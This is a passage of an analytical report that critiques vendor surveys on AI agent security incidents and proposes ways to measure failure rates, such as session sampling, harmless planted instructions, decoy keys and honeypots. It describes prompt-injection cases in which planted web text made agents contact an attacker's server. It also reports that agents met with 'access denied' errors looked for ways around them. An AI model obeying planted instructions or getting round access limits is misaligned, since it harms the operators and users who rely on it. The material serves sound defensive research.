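The highest figure comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. According to a company release on CIO Dive (2026), 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident involving an agent in the previous twelve months. In December 2025 the polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology executives and managers in the US and UK, all at firms with at least 250 employees (Gravitee, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*).

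DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that 52% of firms in a second Gravitee survey, of 900 senior technology leaders, had "experienced" an incident. This was much lower than the first survey's figure from within the previous year, but the fall may only mean that suspected incidents no longer counted. The share of firms running over 150 agents also rose, from 7% in April to 16% in November.

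Some respondents may have understood the questions differently. In the second survey, 58% had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, but only 52% reported an agent incident in the past year. Those who revoked access but reported no agent incident may have had an older incident in mind, or one that an agent didn't cause.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, published two surveys five days apart in April 2026. In *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of 445 respondents surveyed in September and November 2025 reported an agent incident in the past year. Zenity, the company behind the AgentCore demonstration, paid for that survey. In *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65% of 418 respondents surveyed in January 2026 reported an incident. Token Security, which also sells agent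 security, paid for that one. Each sponsor helped write its survey's questionnaire. Two random samples of this size from the same population would almost never differ by 18 percentage points, so most of the gap must come from differences in wording, respondents or timing.

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a third survey, which Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted for Cequence Security with 202 respondents. It found that 65% of organisations had had an agent act outside its intended scope. Only 29% of all respondents reported a measurable impact, while 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. But in Token Security's survey, no respondent said there had been no material business impact. The two surveys' 65% figures measure different things, so they don't confirm each other.

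The lowest figures come from the two smallest samples. VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* covers 107 organisations with more than 100 employees, surveyed in June 2026. Of these, 18% had a confirmed agent incident and 36% had a near-miss. VentureBeat adds the two to get its headline figure of 54%.

In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), 19.5% of 164 security and data leaders answered yes to the question "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" The question sets no time limit, and 46% of the organisations had not started to adopt agents. If all of the roughly 32 yes answers came from the 89 organisations with at least a pilot, 36% of those organisations reported an incident.

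| Survey | Date | Respondents | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | June 2026 | 107 | Confirmed incident | 18% |
| NeuralTrust | August–September 2025 | 164 | Security incident at any time | 19.5% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | Security incident in the past year | 47% |
| Gravitee, second survey | Published November 2026 | 900 | Security or privacy incident in the past year | 52% |
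| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | Agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| EMA for Cequence | Published August 2026 | 202 | Action outside intended scope, including near-misses | 65% |
| Gravitee, first survey | December 2025 | 750 | Experienced or suspected incident in the past year | 88% |

Some surveys cover more than agents. Rallies' *Check Point Finds 78% AI Incidents and 51-Point Security Enforcement Gap* reports that 78% of organisations had "confirmed or suspected" incidents, but these could involve any kind of AI.

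### Who answers, and what they can see

People choose whether to answer a survey, and a manager whose company has just had an incident may be keener than others to fill in one about agent security. VentureBeat describes its sample as self-selected, and the Cloud Security Alliance gives the number of responses but not the number of people it invited.

Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, show how much this can matter. Let v be the true share of organisations affected, a the response rate among those affected, and b the response rate among the rest:

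reported share = (v × a) / (v × a + (1 − v) × b)

Suppose that 20% of organisations had an incident, and that half of them answer a survey about incidents but only a tenth of the others do. The incident rate among respondents is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08) = 56%. A larger sample gathered in the same way would also give 56%. Florêncio and Herley suspect this kind of bias in a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner, which found ten times as many victims as estimates that didn't rely on surveys. Surveys can also underestimate the rate, if companies that had an incident prefer not to discuss it.

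Surveys miss incidents that respondents never noticed. In the EMA survey, 46% could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey of 300 leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Reported confidence is also unreliable. In Token Security's survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, so at least half of the respondents must have given both answers.

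Unnoticed incidents make the reported share too low, while false suspicions make it too high. Nobody has measured either effect, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out.

Few surveys cover prompt injection separately. In NeuralTrust's, 68% named it as a type of incident they had suffered. According to the report, that is 68% of all 164 respondents. This would be about 112 organisations, but 132 reported no incident of any kind. If the 68% applies only to the 32 that did report one, it means about 22 organisations, or 13% of the sample. However, the report's 61% for data leakage doesn't fit a base of 32, since 19 out of 32 is 59% and 20 out of 32 is 63%. Some respondents may have answered about incidents they feared rather than ones they had suffered.

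Small groups also make comparisons unreliable. VentureBeat found an incident or near-miss at 47 of 74 organisations where agents shared credentials (63.5%), and at 9 of 22 where every agent had its own (40.9%). VentureBeat suggests that this gap is significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 46 percentage points, so the data would be compatible with no difference even if the sample were random.

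### How a few answers can dominate

Florêncio and Herley's main concern is surveys that ask for amounts of money. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each dollar of loss a respondent claims adds $200,000 to the national estimate. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. In a 2006 survey of identity theft with almost 5,000 respondents, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers that it judged unreliable. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. Such errors don't cancel out, because respondents can't report a loss below zero but can overstate one without limit.

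A yes-or-no question is safer because each respondent's answer counts equally. But a survey that asked companies how many agent incidents they had would have the same weakness as the loss surveys, because one company with 100,000 agents could report more incidents than all the other respondents combined.

Even yes-or-no surveys can greatly overstate rare events. If 1% of people have experienced a crime and another 1% falsely say they have, half of the reported cases are false. A few false answers would hardly change Gravitee's 52%, but they could substantially change EMA's finding that 3.5% of organisations usually first heard about an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. That 3.5% was seven organisations, so if three of them answered mistakenly, the true share was 2%.

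NeuralTrust's cost figures are respondents' estimates of what a significant incident could cost, not records of losses. Most respondents had never had such an incident. The survey's summary states that 40% "estimate financial losses of $1–10 million" and compares this to the impact of ransomware.

### A share of firms is not a frequency

Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure how many organisations had at least one incident, not how often agents fail. An organisation with one incident counts the same as one with 500. If each of a firm's n agents has an independent chance p of an incident in a year, the chance that the firm has at least one is:

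1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The figures in the next table are calculated backwards from Gravitee's 52%, assuming that every firm has the same number of agents and that each agent handles 10,000 sessions a year.

| Agents per firm | Chance of an incident per agent per year | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 15 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 500 | 0.15% | 0.15 |

Failure rates that differ by a factor of 100 can therefore produce the same headline figure of "half of firms". Like the counts in incident lists, this figure can also rise just because firms run more agents. In VentureBeat's survey, 49% of organisations with 101 to 1,000 employees had an incident or near-miss, compared with 63% of larger ones, which would be expected if larger organisations have more agents.

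Sponsors sometimes blur the distinction between agents ever exceeding their permissions and doing so routinely. Zenity's chief executive called this "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8% of respondents said it never happened. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% said it happened "occasionally or sometimes". The 9 in 10 figure would include an organisation where an agent overstepped its permissions once last year, which few people would call routine.

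### One in eight AI breaches

HiddenLayer (2026), which sells protection for AI systems, announced in March that agents account for "more than 1 in 8 reported AI breaches". According to the announcement, the figure comes from a survey of 250 IT and security leaders, but the web page for HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) refers to research from more than 500 security professionals.

The announcement doesn't give the number of breaches behind the one-in-eight figure. In the same survey, 31% of the 250 respondents didn't know whether they had had an AI breach in the past year, so at most about 172 could have reported one. If each of them reported a single breach, one in eight would be about 22 breaches. The real number is probably smaller, since some respondents presumably had no breach.

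The one-in-eight figure is a share of breaches, so it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to have one. If agents made up 5% of the AI systems in use, that share would mean they suffered breaches nearly three times as often as other AI systems, but if they made up 25%, less than half as often. The share could also rise because other AI systems became safer.

### The untraced 73%

Another widely repeated claim is that 73% of production AI systems have prompt injection. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* credits it to OWASP and states that prompt injection "appears in over 73%" of deployments assessed in security audits. SoftwareSeni credits Cisco with finding prompt injection "weaknesses" in 73% of audited deployments. Neither page identifies the audits, the number of systems or the test auditors used, and the original source remains untraced.

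The credit for the 73% figure may have moved from OWASP to Cisco by accident. Vectra AI's page credits OWASP with the figure, then cites Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026* for two other percentages in the next paragraph. Cisco's report also covers prompt injection, which would make the mistake easy. SoftwareSeni's page also gives a 73.2% attack success rate from controlled studies, which might be the source of the confusion or a coincidence.

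The two wordings don't mean the same thing. Saying that injection "appears" in a deployment suggests that somebody has attacked it, but a deployment can have a weakness that nobody has attacked. If the figure counts weaknesses, it isn't especially high. David C's argument that models can't reliably separate instructions from data implies that a determined auditor could find a weakness in almost any agent that reads outside content. Companies may also commission audits for the systems that worry them most, which would raise the figure. Prompt injection missed the top ten in OWASP's ranking by recorded incidents, which is hard to reconcile with attackers having exploited three quarters of deployments.

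Better-documented figures also change as people repeat them. No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* attributes VentureBeat's result to Gravitee and gives the sample size as over 900 instead of 107. In EMA's survey, 65% of respondents had agents go out of scope. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* presents the 29% with measurable impact as a share of that group, which would be only 19% of all respondents. But the 29% and the 35.6% with near-misses add up to about 65%, so both must be shares of the whole sample.

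### What Check Point's products detected

Security companies also publish counts from the products they sell. Unlike survey answers, these counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but they have other problems. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* states that detections of longer malicious prompt injections rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. The company's blog calls this consistent with indirect injection "becoming a routine attack path".

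The prompts come from organisations that chose to buy Check Point's protection, and these organisations may face more attacks than others or worry about them more. The summary doesn't give the number of customers or prompts, so the rise can't be checked. Google's 32% rise in malicious web content can't be checked either. If Check Point's products scanned a million prompts a month, a rise from 0.2% to 1% would mean 8,000 extra detections. A single customer testing its own defences with 8,000 simulated attacks could produce all of them, as could an update that made the detector more sensitive.

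It's also unclear what the 1% is a share of. The blog charts the detection rate by payload size, so the figure may cover long prompts only. Check Point reasons that longer payloads are more typical of attacks hidden in content or aimed at agents, but length is only indirect evidence of how an attack arrived, since a user can paste a long attack straight into a chatbot.

Detection counts include attacks that would have failed. In the web-page trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models ignored nearly all the planted text, but a filter that blocked every such page would have recorded each one as a stopped attack. The 1% is best read as an upper limit on successful attacks among the prompts observed, and only if the detector misses very few attacks.

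Check Point's report also states that the share of "high-risk" prompts doubled from 2% to 4%. It presents this as evidence about data leakage, but the figure covers prompts that carried a risk of leakage, whether or not any data leaked. Many of these prompts may also come from employees using chatbots rather than from agents.

Arkose Labs' product data cover a different group, the agents that visit its customers' websites. According to Stojan, Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate. The remaining 22.6% isn't a failure rate, because an agent that a fraudster sends to a shop is doing what its operator wants.

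### Why companies publish so little that is comparable

Every sponsor in the survey table except VentureBeat sells something that an alarming result would help to sell. VentureBeat profits from readers' attention. Developers of agents have the opposite incentive, to reassure customers. Florêncio and Herley quote an earlier study's warning that security statistics often come from parties with "a vested interest in under- or over-reporting". These incentives influence which question a company asks and which answer it puts in the headline, but they don't make its figures false. Even so, NeuralTrust published one of the lowest incident rates, together with its survey questions, and Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence that AI has led to entirely new types of attack.

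Definitions can change even within one document. NeuralTrust asked about a "security incident", but its summary reports the positive answers as a "breach". Developers also differ in what they test for their system cards and how they score the results.

Companies have real reasons to withhold detailed results, which can help attackers. If a company revealed that its filter misses 1% of attacks in emails but 30% of those in calendar invitations, attackers would switch to invitations. The traffic also consists of customers' private messages and files. Disclosure can also damage a company's reputation. In HiddenLayer's survey, 85% of respondents supported mandatory disclosure of breaches, but 53% admitted to having withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash.

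These reasons apply much more to details than to totals. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of sessions in a quarter and the number of confirmed incidents among them, and these totals would rarely identify a customer unless the company had very few. Only the companies that run or protect the agents see the traffic, so outsiders can't produce the totals, and the flawed figures are often the only ones available on what happens inside private systems.

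### Questions for a headline percentage

Five questions are usually enough to decide whether a percentage is usable:

1. What did someone count: weaknesses, attempts, suspicions, near-misses or confirmed failures?
2. Out of how many firms, agents or sessions, and over what period?
3. How did those firms or sessions get into the sample?
4. Who checked the cases, and what could they have missed?
5. Does the original document exist, and does it support the claim?

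The claim that 73% of deployments have prompt injection is unusable until someone produces its source. VentureBeat's 54% can be narrowed to a modest but usable finding that 18% of the organisations surveyed, about 19 of 107, reported a confirmed agent incident within twelve months. All 107 were volunteers with more than 100 employees, and nobody outside those organisations verified the incidents.

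## How a sound rate could be measured

Surveys, incident lists and alarm counts depend on someone noticing a failure. A sound measurement would instead start from a known number of sessions, agents or servers and look for failures systematically. Five designs could do this, though they give different rates.

| Design | Rate it can give |
|---|---|
| Expert review of randomly sampled sessions | Failures per session |
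| Harmless test instructions | Share of planted instructions that agents follow |
| Decoy credentials | Keys stolen and used, per agent per day |
| Decoy servers | Attackers per exposed server per day |
| Pooled reports from operators | Failures per session across several companies |

### Reviewing sessions at random

The most direct method is to take a random sample of all the sessions an operator's agents ran in a given period and have experts check each one for failures. Social media companies already measure harmful posts this way. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the posts people saw on Facebook and Instagram, and that a third person settles disagreements between two reviewers. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. Its figures exclude private messages, but an equivalent study of agents would have to include them because many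 agents work in mailboxes.

Simple random sampling wastes effort when failures are rare, since almost every sampled session is harmless. Pinterest avoids this with a method described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Software gives each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores and more views are more likely to be selected. Each selected post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven selection.

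This example applies the method to agents, using invented numbers. A company has 10 million agent sessions in a quarter, and its software flags 100,000 of them as risky. Experts review 5,000 risky sessions, each representing 20, and 5,000 ordinary ones, each representing 1,980. They find 50 failures among the risky sessions and none among the ordinary ones. The estimate is therefore 50 × 20 = 1,000 failures, or one in 10,000 sessions. A simple random sample of 10,000 sessions would have found about one failure, too few to estimate the rate reliably.

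The estimate is least certain for the ordinary group. A single failure there would have added 1,980 to the estimate and almost tripled it. Even with none found, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.06% for the failure rate in that group, or nearly 6,000 more failures. The company would have to review about 30,000 ordinary sessions to lower that limit to 1,000 failures. Sampling risky sessions more heavily therefore helps only with the kinds of failure that the risk score can predict.

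### How many sessions to review

Suppose an operator wants to show that failures occur in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions. By the 3/n rule, it has to review about 300,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no failures:

3 / 300,000 = 1 / 100,000

If the reviewers find one failure, the upper bound rises to about one in 63,000, and the operator would need about 474,000 sessions with no second failure to make the same claim. Measuring the rate takes far more sessions than setting an upper bound. If the true rate is one in 100,000, reviewers need about 10 million sessions to find 100 failures, which would let them estimate the rate to within about 20%.

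Reviewing 300,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of work for one person. Language models can do most of this. At Pinterest, labelling the sample with a model cost less than a tenth as much as human review and took about a fifteenth of the time. A sample of this size is realistic for agents, since Anthropic used 500,000 Claude Code sessions to study when Claude stops to ask questions.

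Because failures are so rare, most of the model's detections would be false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, 300,000 sessions would produce about 300 false alarms, which experts could recheck in about 50 hours. Missed failures are harder to deal with. If the model catches only 80% of failures, the operator needs 375,000 clean sessions instead of 300,000, and has to know that the detection rate is 80%.

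Random sampling also requires a complete list of sessions. Levine and colleagues found agents at Datadog that contacted model providers directly instead of through the company's approved gateway, so a sample of the gateway's traffic would have missed them. Anthropic, a model provider, can't reliably link API calls into sessions, so its random sample of calls gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Agent operators are better placed than model providers to do the review, if their customers agree.

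Even a well-measured rate may not be published. Pinterest has run its system every day for over a year but keeps the rates for sensitive policies confidential. However, it has published the finding that measured rates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is relevant to incident lists. If the same holds for agents, complaints are a poor guide to how often they fail.

### Harmless test instructions

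Reviewing ordinary sessions reveals little about prompt injection if agents rarely encounter planted instructions. With the operator's consent, researchers can instead place a harmless instruction in an email or web page that a deployed agent will read. They can then check the operator's logs to see when the agent read it, and the agent's output to see whether it obeyed. Unlike a laboratory test, this tests the agent with its real tools, settings and safeguards.

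The largest real example involved peer reviewers instead of company agents. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine learning conference ICML hid an instruction in every paper submitted in 2026. The instruction told any language model that read the paper to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew each pair at random from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, so a review was very unlikely to contain the right pair by chance. They also checked every match by hand.

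The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They give this as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those who had agreed to the ban must be higher. The method misses reviewers who removed the instruction or reworded the model's text, and the trick was public knowledge for most of the review period.

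In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, while OpenAI's and ByteDance's closed models followed planted web text in 0.6% of trials. One likely reason for the gap is that adding a phrase to a review fits the task, while printing random numbers instead of a summary doesn't. The main bias of the design is that a model that would refuse to send a stranger a password may still follow a harmless instruction, so the result could greatly overstate the danger. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking for an action that looks harmful but isn't, such as emailing a fake customer file to an address they control.

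The test can be small, because a few hundred messages can be enough to put a useful upper bound on how often agents follow injected instructions. If agents read 1,000 independent test instructions and follow none, the upper bound is 0.3%. Researchers should avoid using a visit to a simple link as the sign that an agent followed an instruction, because mail filters often open links and their visits would be counted too.

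Some site owners already run crude versions of this test. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,499 planted prompts on the web designed to make an AI reader reveal itself, typically by including a certain word in its response. Another 598 are designed to make it take a revealing action, such as contacting an outside address. Attackers use the same method. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes planted prompts that apparently instructed agents to run a command that contacted the attacker's server, so the attacker learned which agents had obeyed. Neither site owners nor attackers know how many agents read the text and ignored it, but a consenting operator could supply that number from its logs.

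As with laboratory tests, the result has to be combined with a separate estimate of how often agents meet real attacks.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a working key but opens nothing of value, and it alerts its owner when anyone tries to use it. An operator can put a different decoy in the files or messages that each agent handles, then count the alerts. If 10,000 agents each hold a decoy for 30 days and there are no alerts, the operator has observed 300,000 agent-days without a detected theft. The upper bound on the rate is then one stolen and used key per 100,000 agent-days, assuming thieves find decoys as attractive as real keys and the thefts are independent.

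Decoys are cheap to set up. The newsletter tl;dr sec lists a free tool from the security company Tracebit that adds decoy Amazon cloud keys to the automated pipelines developers use to build software. Tracebit's decoys have already caught thieves looking for agents' credentials. ai.rud.is (2026) describes a scanner that posed as various AI companies' web crawlers and searched for files including the settings of Claude Desktop and Cursor. The scanner stole decoy Amazon credentials, which triggered alerts when someone used them.

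CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports on decoy Amazon keys that researchers exposed on an AI server for five days in May. In six cases, someone first used a stolen key within about 30 to 105 seconds, and in a seventh after 37 minutes. Some of the machines that used the keys had never contacted the server, so its logs would not have identified them. One key was still in use at least 17 hours after the researchers shut down the server, so a study has to keep monitoring the keys after the exposure ends.

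These cases show how quickly thieves act, but they don't give a rate for agents, because the researchers left the keys where anyone could find them. You also can't tell from an alarm how the thief got the key. Someone who broke into the computer could have copied it from a file without involving the agent. One solution is to plant two decoy keys, one in the file and one in a message that only the agent reads. If someone uses only the second key, the leak probably passed through the agent.

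Most of the bias is towards undercounting. If an agent prints a decoy key to a log, the key triggers no alert until someone uses it. Decoy keys also can't detect the theft of customer records or private email.

The same idea works with tools. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, describes giving an agent fake tools with names such as "admin_shell", which no ordinary task requires. It treats any call to one as a confirmed injection, with no false alarms. That claim is too strong, because agents in OpenAI's tests that met an "access denied" error often looked for a way around it without any attacker's prompting. Such an agent might well try "admin_shell". A call would show that the agent tried to use access it didn't need, but someone would still have to read the session to find out why.

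### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, has no real users, so almost anyone who connects is scanning or attacking. It measures how often attackers come to an exposed system. That matters for agents because, as Zhou and colleagues found, a large share of MCP servers on the internet accept calls from strangers.

OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a test in which researchers left a decoy MCP server open from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 communicated through MCP, and 24 exploited it. If the server was up for about 80 days, a new source exploited it every three or four days on average. The attackers later used three stolen credentials against a live Amazon account.

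Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but a few busy exploiters could account for much of the rise. The 24 exploiters ran 1,131 commands, file reads and searches for secrets, an average of 47 each. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoy AI systems, and this total is hard to interpret for the same reason. Eight addresses sent nearly 600 of the requests, and a little over 20 addresses sent almost 3,000 others. Counting distinct attackers per server per day would be more informative than counting attempts, although one attacker can use many addresses.

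Researchers can also use decoys to look for attackers that are AI agents. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions in decoy servers and watched for visitors who followed them within about two seconds, faster than a person could read and type. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents, roughly one per million. At least one of the eight responded so slowly that it was probably a person. The results date from January 2025, so they are weak evidence about attackers now.

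A decoy's design strongly affects what it records. Reworr and Volkov gave theirs tempting names that suggested a defence ministry and listed them in search engines that hackers use, which would attract more attacks than an ordinary server gets. Experienced attackers may avoid decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which an attacking agent correctly identified common decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included clues, compared with 19% without them. A decoy's records may therefore overrepresent careless attackers relative to skilled ones.

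Running several decoys side by side helps because the same attackers scan them all. GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, set up one open MCP decoy, one that required a key and one that imitated a developer's computer. Comparing attacks on the first two would show how much requiring a key reduces them, even if neither rate matches the rate on a real server.

A decoy can also be placed in an agent's settings. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes adding an entry for a fake server to the file that lists an agent's tools. Anyone who contacts that server has probably read the file, so the decoy detects intruders who have already reached the machine. None of these decoys measures how often planted text hijacks an agent.

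### Pooled reports

One operator may have too few sessions to estimate the rate of rare failures. If ten operators each review 30,000 random sessions and find no failures, each can claim only a rate below one in 10,000. Together they have 300,000 sessions and can claim an average rate below one in 100,000. They could send their totals to an independent body that publishes only the sum, so no operator would have to admit to a particular failure.

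For agents, the nearest example is a pair of incidents that companies shared anonymously for METR's list. The companies supplied no session totals, and METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or chose not to report.

The main bias in a voluntary pool would come from which companies join. Those with good monitoring and few failures have the least to lose by reporting, so the pool could make agents look safer than they are. The companies would also need to use the same definitions. If one counts every blocked attempt and another counts only incidents that lost money, their figures can't be meaningfully added together.

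### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

When no one can review sessions, researchers can sometimes use the overlap between two incident lists to estimate how many cases both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that list A has 60 agent incidents and list B has 45, with 15 on both. These numbers are invented. List B contains 15 of list A's 60 cases, or a quarter. If B also caught a quarter of all incidents, its 45 cases imply a total of 180:

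60 × 45 / 15 = 180

The two lists together contain 60 + 45 − 15 = 90 different cases, so an estimated total of 180 leaves another 90 on neither list. Because the overlap is only 15 cases, the total could be anywhere from about 120 to 230 through chance alone.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. Lists compiled from the same news stories break this assumption, because a deleted database that makes headlines gets onto both and a leak that goes unreported gets onto neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If shared news coverage raised the overlap from 15 to 30, the formula would give 60 × 45 / 30 = 90 incidents, half the earlier figure, even though the actual number of incidents was the same. If everything on B were also on A, the estimate would be 60, as if A included every incident.

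Other errors raise the estimate by making the overlap between the lists too small. This happens if the lists describe the same event so differently that nobody matches the two entries, or if one list specialises in coding agents and the other in customer service.

The estimate would be better if its sources found failures in unrelated ways. For example, an operator could compare customers' complaints with the failures that reviewers find in its logs. The estimate would still cover only failures that each source had some chance of finding, so it would leave out a leak that left no trace in the logs and caused no visible damage. It would also be a count of incidents, which the operator would have to divide by the number of sessions to get a rate.

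### Combining the public figures

The public data do allow a rough estimate for an agent that reads web pages at random. About 8 pages per million contain planted instructions, and closed models followed such instructions in 0.6% of trials:

0.000008 × 0.006 = 0.000000048

That is about one followed instruction per 20 million page reads, but the true rate could easily be several times higher. When Khodayari and colleagues gave the models plain text instead of the page's code, every group of models followed the instructions at least 2.4% of the time, and small models followed them 8% of the time. At those rates, agents would follow one instruction per 5 million reads and one per 1.6 million, respectively. Pages that show planted text only to AI visitors would raise the rate further, but nobody knows by how much.

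Most of the instructions followed would only spoil a summary. Prompts aimed at theft or destruction appear on at most 0.13 pages per million, so an agent that followed them at the same rate would obey at most one per 1.3 billion random page reads. This is a rate of obeyed prompts rather than completed thefts, because the models in the trials had no tools.

The estimate is almost useless for judging the risk to someone an attacker has targeted. An attacker who knows that a company's agent reads its support mailbox can send it an email, which makes exposure nearly certain, so the risk depends almost entirely on whether the attack works. Professional red-teamers succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, about 750,000 times the rate for random page reads. The attacker can also keep sending emails. If each of 100 emails has an independent one in 1,000 chance of working,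 the chance that at least one works is about 10%.

An average over all users can hide this. If a million users' agents each read 1,000 random pages, then at the rates above they would follow about 50 planted instructions, fewer than one of them aimed at theft or destruction. If attackers also sent one message each to 100 of those users, and the messages succeeded as often as the red-teamers' attacks on Opus 5, they would hijack about four agents. Those 100 users, 0.01% of the total, would then suffer most of the serious attacks.

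The next table shows how far each input to the calculation varies in the evidence so far.

| Input | Low value | High value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a page or message contains planted instructions | 8 per million (random web page) | Nearly 1 (message to a targeted agent) | About 125,000 |
| Chance that the agent follows them | 0.6% (ordinary web text, closed models) | 31.5% (red-teamers against Opus 4.8) | About 50 |
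| Chance that a dangerous action goes through | 11% (auto mode) | 86% (people approving commands) | About 8 |

Exposure matters most by far, but it is also the input with the least public data for email, shared documents and private chats. A single operator counting planted instructions in a random sample of incoming email would fill a much larger gap than doubling the number of laboratory tests, which would narrow the range in the second row a little.

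### A minimum report

An operator could publish, in half a page, the information needed for a usable rate. The invented retailer's report on its support agent might look like this, with the new numbers also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | January 1 to December 31 |
| Use | 400,000 sessions, 1.6 million tool calls |
| Permissions | Read email and customer records; pay refunds, with staff approval for new cards |
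| Attacks, by stage | 400 exposures, 40 attempted refunds, 10 refunds paid, 6 never recovered |
| Failures without an attacker | 15 refunds to the wrong customer, 2 leaked passwords |
| How staff found them | Software checked every session; staff reviewed all flags and 10,000 random unflagged sessions |
| Detector error | Missed 8 of 50 known failures; flagged 12 of 10,000 harmless sessions |

Listing attacks by stage prevents readers from mistaking 400 exposures for 400 thefts. Reporting the number of both sessions and tool calls lets them compare the agent with others measured in either unit. The agent's permissions matter because an agent that can only read email can't pay a fraudulent refund, however often attackers hijack it. Readers can use the detector's error rates to correct the counts, or to see that the counts are too uncertain to correct.

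To fill in the table, the retailer needs records that link each request with the text the agent read, the tools it called, the account it used and the result. Levine and colleagues also recommend recording the exact model version, because versions can respond differently to the same prompt. They report that more than 70% of organisations use three or more models. An operator that changes models in June should therefore report the two halves of the year separately.

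### What current laws would produce

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the necessary records. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to build in automatic logging, monitor the systems after sale and report serious incidents. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to track and report serious incidents.

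The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A large theft of personal data might qualify, but a leaked API key usually wouldn't. An operator could count sessions from the logs, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish that total beside the number of incidents. Many office assistants and coding agents also fall outside the high-risk category.

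US state laws have similar gaps. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 15 days. These are mainly events that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws apply only to developers of large models, so a shop wouldn't have to report that its support agent paid a fraudulent refund. State data breach laws cover ordinary companies, but companies must report only how many people's data was taken, not whether an agent was involved or how many sessions their agents had.

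The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but it could give outsiders access to the logs. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An audit of controls checks whether safeguards exist and work as the company describes. This can be done without counting failures, so the standards would have to require counts explicitly. An auditor could then draw its own random sample of sessions and publish the totals without revealing any customer's data.
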